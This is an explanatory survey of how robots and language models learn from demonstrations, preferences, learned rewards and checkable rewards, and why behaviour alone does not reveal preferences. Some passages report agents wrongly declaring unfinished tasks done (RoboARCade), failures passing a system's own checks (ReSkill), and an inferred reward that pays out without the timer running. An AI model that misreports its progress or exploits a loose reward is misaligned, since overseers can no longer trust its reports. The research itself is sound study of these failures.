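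### How many demonstrations a robot arm needs

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested four such policies on a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The task was to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second, matching arm that the robot copied. Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned the task mostly from scratch. ACT predicts a block of 100 movements at once, while Diffusion Policy starts from random movements and refines them step by step. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, also take a written instruction and had already trained on recordings from other robots, π0.5 on far more of them.

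A demonstration lasted 17 seconds, or about 514 frames. ACT covers that with five or six blocks, so it has far fewer points at which it can react badly to its last mistake. The table gives successes over attempts.

| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
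| Diffusion Policy | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT always moved but usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it generally reached the ball but then often lost its grip, and with 100 both problems nearly disappeared. Earlier training on other robots helped π0.5 greatly when demonstrations were scarce, but its success rate stayed near 70 per cent from 25 demonstrations onwards. Its remaining failures were mostly in grasping.

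Two of the policies often failed to move. SmolVLA's arm never started in 94 of 200 attempts, and Diffusion Policy's never started in 106 of 110. Cowling then cut the opening seconds of each demonstration, before the operator moved, and Diffusion Policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts (the table shows this version). The simplest explanation is that the policy had learned to stay still in the starting position. If the arm doesn't move, the next picture looks the same, so the policy stays still again. The operator knew when to begin, but the pictures did not contain that information, so the Markov assumption failed.

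ACT never froze, but the time it typically took to start rose from 0.6 seconds with 12 demonstrations to 1.3 seconds with 200. Training on more examples of the operator's pause may have made ACT copy it more faithfully.

The engineer's choices could matter more than the number of recordings. When Cowling retrained only 0.07 per cent of π0.5's weights, a common way to save memory, the arm succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts. When Cowling retrained the whole part of the network that produces movements, the arm succeeded in 130 of 200.

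These results come from one task, one arm and one operator, and the training time was the same for every amount of data. Training therefore used each frame about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12, so the flat stretches in the table may be due to too little training. Small differences are also unreliable, because two tests of the same policy differed by an average of 2 out of 10.

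Two hundred demonstrations of this task amount to less than an hour of recorded movement, but harder tasks need far more. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics*, a project report from the developers of an open-source robotics library, describes a two-armed robot that folds random T-shirts with a 90 per cent success rate. To reach that rate, the team collected about 131 hours of demonstrations on eight robots.

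### Robots that learn from their own failures

A robot trained only to copy recorded actions can't learn from dropping a cup, because the recording shows an action it shouldn't copy. *Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that lets the robot learn from failures. This network estimates Q, the long-run value of an action, using a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. It can learn from both successful and failed runs because it predicts results instead of copying movements.

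The clone, which never changes, proposes several short sequences of movement at each step (32 in one of the simulated tests), and the Q network scores them. The robot carries out a weighted average of the proposals, weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/λ), the same formula used to model a noisily rational person. Giridhar and colleagues set λ to 1 and kept the scores between 0 and 1, so the best proposal gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of the worst. After each batch of runs, the software trains the Q network on both the successes and the failures.

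On a real two-armed robot, the researchers started from 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 20 attempts for each task:

| Method | Stacking cups | Putting a card into a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 40% | 25% |
| Clone retrained on its own successes | 55% | 30% |
| Q network trained on demonstrations only | 65% | 40% |
| Q network after five rounds | 90% | 80% |

The method in the second row used only the successful runs, so the comparison shows the value of using the failures too. However, the robot can choose only among movements the clone proposes. If the clone never succeeds at a task, the Q network has no successful attempt to build on, and the method cannot learn the task. A person labelled each real attempt as a success or a failure, although Giridhar and colleagues say there was no human intervention.

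Chen and colleagues go further and calculate what the robot should have done. Their method resembles DAgger, but learned models replace the expert. For each moment in a failed run, the software finds a similar moment in a successful one and uses it to generate alternative actions. One model predicts the result of each alternative, and another estimates how close that result is to success. The policy then trains on the best alternative as the label for that moment.

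The researchers checked these labels by putting the robot back into 30 failed situations. The action the models ranked highest led to a recovery 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest once. The models do best when the robot has strayed only a little. All 14 failed runs with small deviations gave usable corrections, compared with 10 of 15 with larger ones. In another eight failed runs, the scene had changed so much that the task could no longer be completed, yet the software still accepted some corrections in three of them.

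For each task, the robot began with 25 demonstrations and then made two rounds of 20 attempts. Average success over five tasks on a mobile robot rose from 41.3 to 76.0 per cent after one round and 85.3 per cent after two. Including two further tasks on a different arm, the average rose from 40 to 81 per cent. Each figure for a single task on the mobile robot comes from only 15 trials, but the overall improvement is much too large to be chance. During these rounds, people reset the scene after each attempt and recorded whether it had worked, but supplied no corrections.

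### Training without demonstrations of the task

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues removed the task demonstrations as well in *Cléo* (December 2026). Cléo is an AI agent that does the work of a robotics engineer. It builds a practice environment, generates data there, trains a policy and repeats the process until the policy is ready for a real robot. The agent does its slow reasoning during development, and the robot then runs a small, fast policy. Zhang and colleagues report that these policies can react quickly, handle objects precisely and coordinate several arms.

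This division of labour suits what current models can do. Anthropic found that general-purpose models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. That controller may have learned from demonstrations.

Robots learning short handling tasks now depend much less on people for data, because not every new task needs new recordings. An expert using DAgger may have to give thousands of labels, while the person in Giridhar and colleagues' experiment answered yes or no once per attempt. With Cléo, nobody has to demonstrate the task.

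Engineers now use much of the human data at an earlier stage of training. Chen and colleagues first trained their models on about a million samples from videos of people handling everyday objects. Leaving out the videos lowered the final success rate on the five tasks from 85.3 to 52.0 per cent. People recorded these videos before anyone chose the robot's tasks, and engineers can reuse them for new tasks. A robot may still need demonstrations for a task unlike anything in the videos.

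People also decide what counts as success, and automatic checks are not yet a reliable substitute for their judgement. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its own robot programs. Its average success rate over ten tasks rose from 30.0 to 86.2 per cent on the layouts used for development. But in a tool-storage task, 24 of the last 26 failures had passed the system's own checks for each stage of the task.

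Practice does not necessarily correct this. In a simulated benchmark, *RoboARCade* (2026), AI agents initially solved 19 of 50 trials, and in 12 of the 31 failures the agent stopped and wrongly declared the task done. After learning from earlier attempts, the agents solved between 26 and 32 trials, depending on the method. False declarations still numbered between 12 and 15, and made up at least 63 per cent of the remaining failures. The agents had mostly stopped running out of time, but had not become better at recognising an unfinished task.

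In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents produced every robot design, but the researchers built the machines and judged each real-world result from video. Judging a finished attempt takes much less work than giving a demonstration, but it comes too late to prevent an accident. *RoboColosseum* (2026) let three general-purpose AI models control real arms without any demonstrations. A human operator supervised the robots and could send the models guidance during a run, and some evaluations ended early for safety.

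## Language models, from copying text to learned and checked rewards

The general-purpose models that controlled robot arms without demonstrations had already learned from people's writing. Before releasing a chatbot, a company usually trains the model on prompts paired with answers that people wrote. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning applied to text.

### Text as a series of decisions

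A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. From the state "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" completes the sentence. Fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximises

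Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every token in the human answers. With a camera picture for s and a steering direction for a, the same formula would train a driving clone.

The dynamics are what make text unusual. Unlike the next camera picture from a moving car, the next state of a text is certain, because it is the old text with the new token on the end. A model can therefore practise as much as its owner's computers allow, with no simulator to build and nothing to crash. The missing part is the reward, since no rule gives a number for helpfulness. (The certainty also ends once the model talks to a person or runs a program, because the reply then becomes part of the next state.)

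Mistakes can be harder to correct in text than in driving. The usual argument for letting a learner practise is that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that this doesn't obviously apply to a model that can only add tokens and never delete them. Models that reason at length before answering can get round this by writing that an attempt has failed and starting another. Human answers seldom include failed attempts, so a model trained to copy them has little chance to learn to do this.

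### A game between a critic and a learner

In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a learner improves through practice without needing a reward from outside. GAIL trains two networks, the learner and a critic, against each other. The critic receives behaviour from the expert and the learner and estimates which of them produced it. The learner gets a higher reward when the critic rates its behaviour as more likely to be the expert's.

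Suppose that experts give the unit in 90 per cent of their answers to physics questions, and the learner does so in 30 per cent. If the critic sees equal numbers of answers from each, experts wrote 90 of every 120 answers with a unit, or 75 per cent, but only 10 of every 80 without one, or 12.5 per cent. The learner therefore gets a higher reward for giving the unit, and training makes it do so more often. Once the learner gives the unit as often as the experts do, the critic has to use another difference, such as the length of the answer. Training ends when the critic can do no better than guess.

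Abbeel and Ng's feature matching had the same structure. In both cases the reward player and the learner compete over

J(expert, r) − J(learner, r)

where J is the average total reward under r. The reward player picks the r that makes this gap as large as possible, and the learner changes its policy to close it. Abbeel and Ng had to list the features in advance, whereas GAIL's critic finds them for itself, which is what makes the method usable for images and text.

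A perfect GAIL learner leaves no useful reward behind, because the critic's verdict is then one half for everything. The method that rescued the damaged "ant" in the test by Fu and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), deals with this by fixing the form of the verdict:

probability of "expert" = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a | s))

When this settles at one half, r equals log π(a | s). On its own, this reward only restates the policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split r into a shaping term and a reward that depends only on the state, and kept the reward.

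### Learning to reason from answers alone

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied the adversarial game to reasoning. Its data consisted of questions and expert answers, without the thinking that led to them. Direct cloning is difficult here because the probability that a reasoning model gives a certain answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to add up. The paper's method, RARO, instead learns a reward for the finished answer and lets the model work out its own reasoning by practice. In theory, the reward changes according to the difference between the expert answers and the model's answers, the same observed-minus-expected rule that set the weights for Pittsburgh's taxi drivers.

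A plain GAIL critic made training unstable. As the model improved, its answers became harder to tell from the expert's, and the critic's judgements became noisy. Cai and colleagues therefore gave the critic both answers to the same question and let it declare a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and a smaller reward for a tie. If a tie is worth 0.55, one of the values they tried, the critic should choose an answer only when it is more than 55 per cent confident. The same language model serves as critic and answers the questions, and the critic also trains on old answers so that it doesn't forget differences it has learned to detect.

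They tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models, using three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. In the third task, the model wrote poems, and GPT-5 compared each with an expert's poem on the same prompt.

| Training | Countdown, correct (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath, correct (7 billion) | Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) |
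|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Practice with a program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | not possible |

On DeepMath, copying the answers did not improve the model's accuracy, while the game raised it by 13 points. The best rival method that used no checker reached 49.3 per cent. In Countdown, the trained model tried combinations and backtracked when a result was too high, which the clone did not do. Its accuracy therefore rose with more thinking time, from 33.1 per cent with a limit of 256 tokens to 61.3 per cent with 4,096, while the clone's stayed at 40.7 per cent.

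The critic was useful after training too. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose between them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent.

The mathematics results are more solid, since only another language model judged the poems. But imitation suits mathematics unusually well, because an expert's answer and a correct answer are the same thing. In poetry, a model can improve on the expert's work, but the game only gives it a reason to match the expert. The critic is rewarded for recognising the expert's poem, so if the model wrote a plainly better one, a good critic would learn to tell the two apart and the model would lose.

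### Judging instead of demonstrating

Companies have mostly taken their rewards from a different kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The usual model of their choices is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. If the first is ahead by 1, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time. This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. Engineers fit a network, the reward model, to the recorded choices, and then train the language model to score well on it.

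IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, so it needs an assumption about how the demonstrator plans. A reward model fitted to comparisons needs only an assumption about how people judge finished answers. The judges can also prefer an answer that none of them could have written, so their writing skill doesn't limit the model, though their taste and biases do affect the reward. Swamy and colleagues add that many people's combined choices can rank A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single reward can fit.

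Fitting a reward model first is mathematically odd, because it can't contain more information than the comparisons it is fitted to, and text that the language model writes for practice adds no new human opinion. Methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly. Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions, with rewards and policies drawn from equivalent families, both approaches produce the same policy. They proved a similar equivalence for fine-tuning on demonstrations.

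In practice, the longer route through a reward model works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both routes. For the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison for DPO. GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the longer route's summaries more often, by a margin of 10 to 12 percentage points that hardly changed with the amount of data. Nearly tripling the amount of practice text made almost no difference, so the volume of text does not explain the advantage.

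Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a learner can work out what counts as success by seeing that people prefer runs that reach the exit without passing through walls. Learning the policy directly would require data that shows the right direction in every square. A learner that first learns a simple reward needs to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

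Two tests support this by removing the difference in difficulty between writing and judging. When the summaries were only two words long, writing was about as easy as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. The other test scored each summary by its overlap with a particular human summary of the same post, and the advantage disappeared. A judge has to know all those human summaries to score this way, and anyone who knows them can write them out. Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the writer picked out good summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the writer.

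These results come from one kind of task and fairly small models, and Swamy and colleagues present the explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. Still, the results are rare experimental support for Ng and Russell's old claim that the reward is the most succinct description of a task. They also limit that claim to tasks where good work is easier to recognise than to produce.

### Rewards written as code

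If a reward is simple, it may be short enough to write as a program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to infer such programs from demonstrations. The model reads some expert runs and some random ones, then writes several Python functions that should give high numbers to the expert's states and low numbers to the rest. The software scores each function with a version of the AIRL formula. It then shows the language model the better functions along with states they got wrong, prompts it for corrected versions, and keeps the best. This can go on for a hundred rounds. In some tests an agent also trained on the best reward, and its runs were added to the negative examples, so that any loophole it had found would lower the reward's score in the next round.

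The main tests used BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". The demonstrations came from a program that solves the levels, so they lacked the flaws of human demonstrations. The table shows the success rates of agents trained on each reward.

| Level | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
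| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

In the second row, the agent trained on the inferred reward did better than the one trained on the true reward. The true reward is given only for success, while the programs that GRACE produces can also give partial credit, for example for getting closer to the target. The small number of demonstrations is less surprising given that the language model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about doors, keys and balls.

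For every level, GRACE found a reward that ranked all the expert's states above all the others. As in Ng and Russell's grid world, fitting the examples did not determine the goal. One reward for the two doors ignored the order in which the agent should open them, and one for the two balls checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both, but not where. An extra example of the mistake is enough to correct either reward.

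A person can find such errors by reading the code. Sapora and colleagues print a reward of about 220 lines that GRACE inferred from recordings of people setting a timer on an Android phone. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the right leading digits, and 100 for the exact time, whether or not the timer is running. If the code finds no duration in the instruction, it defaults to one minute. Someone who wants the timer to start can see that the reward doesn't require this and change the code before any agent trains on it. If the same reward were a neural network, they could discover the problem only from the network's behaviour.

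This works less well when the state is hard to put into words. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, GRACE's rewards led to scores of at most about 5,900, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. For a task like "navigate to the cat", someone would first have to supply a program that recognises cats.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the reward doesn't have to be inferred because a program can check whether an answer is correct. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. This raised the share of problems the Countdown model solved from 2.0 to 57.7 per cent. The starting model's few correct answers were enough to learn from, but a model that never succeeds gets no training signal.

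Demonstrations can help a learner past that first stage. In the board game Go, Sun and van der Schaar's example, the aim is clear, but a program that plays at random will hardly ever beat a competent opponent. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) therefore began by learning from human games. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. It knew only the rules, started from random play, and played against itself. Its opponent was always as good as it was, so every game produced a winner to learn from, even at the start. At each move it used a network to help it search ahead, and the network was then trained to predict both the result of the search and the winner of the game. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network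 but was worse at winning.

Mathematics is now the clearest case. A program checks every step of a proof written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and the proof either passes or fails. In November 2026 AI produced such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions that it came via Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. The same model solved 98 per cent of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, at under three dollars each, according to the abstract quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day.

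No mathematician had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to demonstrate, so demonstrations don't limit a system's skill where success can be checked. AlphaGo Zero showed that human data is unnecessary for Go, but the proofs don't show this for mathematics, since these models began by learning from an enormous amount of human text. People also still choose the theorem and have to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

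### Research proposals, where nobody has a checker

It may take years to find out whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, and nobody learns how rejected proposals would have turned out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models at least agree with experienced researchers about proposals for AI safety research.

A model wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the estimated agreement between researchers was 53 per cent, hardly better than chance. After it, agreement was 68 per cent among judgements that researchers felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these at 77 per cent. A reward model trained on first impressions of proposals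 like these would be fitted largely to noise.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 per cent of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other work. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap.

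TASTE measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also score badly. Two other tests make that explanation for low scores less likely. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, written from the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' topics but rarely their concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that these ideas were weak rather than opportunities researchers had missed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Neither test is proof, because both still relied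 on the opinions of people or other judges.

The results are different when the outcome of an experiment supplies the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed problems in AI development and let them design a series of experiments, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on each problem. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Choosing experiments also requires research judgement, but here each choice soon produces a measured result.

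Language models may be no better at judging research proposals than at producing them. In *rTaste* (2026), each agent proposed five small, cheap experiments and then chose one. About three in five of the larger models' proposals passed an audit by other language models. The agents were worse at judging, with no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the first one it had written down. If this is typical, a reward model for research ideas would lack the advantage of judging over producing that Swamy and colleagues found for summaries.

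A model's judgement can also depend on the wording of its instruction. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), the older open model Llama 3.3 recognised 5.4 per cent of the weak proposals under a standard instruction and 55.6 per cent under an aggressive one. The aggressive instruction also led it to reject about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had accepted before. Training against such a judge would reward whatever the instruction's wording happened to favour.

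Much ordinary work has no checker either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Developers already consider this difference when they decide what to hand over. Anthropic has let agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 do safety research with little supervision. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a way to reduce one known failure in a small model, trains the model for about half an hour and tries again. Anthropic chose this work partly because an objective benchmark can show whether a fix succeeds. It cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because the people judging its work can miss its errors.

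## A proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

People make mistakes when they demonstrate a task, so to learn what they want, a machine has to work out which of their actions were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to do this. The machine must also assume something about how people choose.

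### A person as a planner and a reward

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is the person's reward function, with values between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the process that turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. Together they produce the policy π:

p(R) = π

The machine can observe only π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume the easiest case, in which the machine is given everything the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. It must then split π back into p and R.

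In an invented example, a diner eats dessert whenever a waiter offers one. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational, picks the best action | 1 | −1 | Eats |
| Perfectly anti-rational, picks the worst action | −1 | 1 | Eats |
| Ignores the reward and always eats | Any | Any | Eats |

All three predict the diner's behaviour perfectly. But a helper who thinks the diner is rational should bring dessert, and a helper who thinks the diner is anti-rational should take it away. If the diner ignores rewards, the behaviour gives a helper no guidance.

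The general theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.

This ambiguity is worse than the one in the grid world, which an observer could reduce by watching the person in other tasks. A rational person with reward R and an anti-rational person with reward −R act identically in every task, so observing more tasks cannot tell them apart.

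Paul Christiano had raised the same difficulty in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version, the machine has unlimited data about what a person would do. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites the post for the point that even infinite data leaves more than one explanation possible, since any behaviour could come from a term in the reward or from a bias in the planner. More data helps a machine predict what people will do, including their mistakes, but doesn't show which actions are mistakes.

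### What a wrong guess can cost

Playing safe achieves little for a machine that knows nothing about the reward, as Mindermann and Armstrong show using a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017). A policy's regret is the difference between the total reward it collects and the most that any policy could have collected. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

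A short argument shows why. Take any reward R and its negative, −R. Whatever the machine does, its total under −R is minus its total under R, so the two cancel when we add the regrets:

regret under R + regret under −R = best total under R − worst total under R

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under R. Since the two regrets add up to at least this much, one of them must be at least half of it. Choosing the R with the largest possible regret gives the result.

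In the diner example, serving dessert every time has a regret of 0 or 2, depending on which reward is right. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 under either reward, half the worst case, and no strategy can guarantee less. This guarantee covers the worst case over every conceivable reward, including many that nobody has, so it doesn't predict how badly a real assistant would do.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

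When many theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. They then construct three useless explanations that are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
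- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- the greedy planner and its reward with both signs reversed.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so any pair that explains the policy becomes a program for it once we add an instruction to run the planner. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no such pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The useless pairs consist of the policy program and a few extra lines, so they might take 1,000,100 bits, which is within 200 bits of the shortest possible explanation.

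An explanation that matches our own view of the person probably needs more information, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. If that takes 10,000 extra bits, a standard simplicity rule, which halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, practically excludes it.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this last step but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for each kind of purchase and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, so the policy alone cannot determine them. Even if the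 argument were wrong and the sensible explanation were as short as the useless ones, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The new pair adds only two minus signs to the old one. So for every account of a person who wants R and mostly gets it, there is an equally simple account of a person who wants the opposite and fails just as consistently.

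All of these lengths depend on the programming language. A language could even be designed to write the correct pair as the single symbol 0. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as finding the largest number or adding a minus sign increase the length by no more than a small constant, c. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open question. This exception has little practical use, though, because ordinary languages express these operations in a few lines, and only someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language that favours it.

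Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers adding a program's running time to its length. This seems to count against the greedy planner, which runs the person's policy once for every available action, but a slightly longer planner can detect that the reward only encodes the policy and run it just once. Another proposal is to require that the planner and the reward be about equally complex. That excludes the three useless pairs, but a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

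### What happens without an assumption about the planner

The one-line proof uses a planner that turns every possible goal into the same behaviour, which no human mind does. The proof no longer works if the learner considers only noisily rational planners. A further assumption can then determine the reward completely. For example, Rawat and Rust cite a condition by van der Laan and colleagues (2026), under which the analyst knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

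Mindermann and Armstrong accept that such restrictions help, and conclude that every learner needs one. They call these restrictions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A learner cannot get them from behaviour. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

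Shah and colleagues tested how weak an assumption about the demonstrator could be while still allowing rewards to be inferred. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators gave in to nearby temptations, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. A neural network replaced the planner, and the software adjusted the network and the rewards until together they predicted the recorded moves.

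In one version, the researchers supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so the network could learn the person's biases before inferring the other rewards. In another, they supplied no rewards but first trained the network to plan perfectly, in effect assuming that people are nearly rational. The table compares these versions with fixed assumptions and with a network that had neither the rewards nor the training. The middle column shows the share of the maximum reward that an ideal planner collected when it followed the inferred reward.

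| Treatment of the planner | Reward collected, average of all 12 | Correct predictions on new grids, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfectly rational | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from nothing | 2.6% | 72.4% |

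The last row illustrates the theorem. Its network predicted the demonstrator's moves best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Adding the modest assumption that people are close to rational raised the reward collected from 2.6 to 86.4 per cent.

Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning program recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network that had learned from known rewards. They concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their averages are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests, because the exact program recovered only 71.9 per cent across all 12 demonstrators. It failed almost completely with two of those who made random errors. Each simulated person also had the same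 biases on every grid, whereas a real person may be patient at work and impulsive in a restaurant.

### Temptation and false beliefs

A stronger assumption specifies in advance how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both rewards are 30 days later, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then changes their mind when the day comes.

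In the main example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to another branch of the shop that she could have reached sooner. Her route makes sense if she preferred the café but failed to foresee the temptation. Beth foresees it and takes a longer route to the café. The algorithm considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route.

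In one test, somebody went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The algorithm gave a 59 per cent probability that this person preferred the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the long walk as a random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, so the algorithm's agreement with people partly reflects how unclear the evidence is.

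People's explanations also depended on what they knew about the walker. In another test, 120 people first learned that the walker knew the area and usually went to the café, and they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other participants, who weren't told this, more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open.

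Evans and colleagues could not check their algorithm against anyone's true preferences, so they used human judgement as the standard. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the judges supplied the normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues say that finding an alternative standard is a priority for later work.

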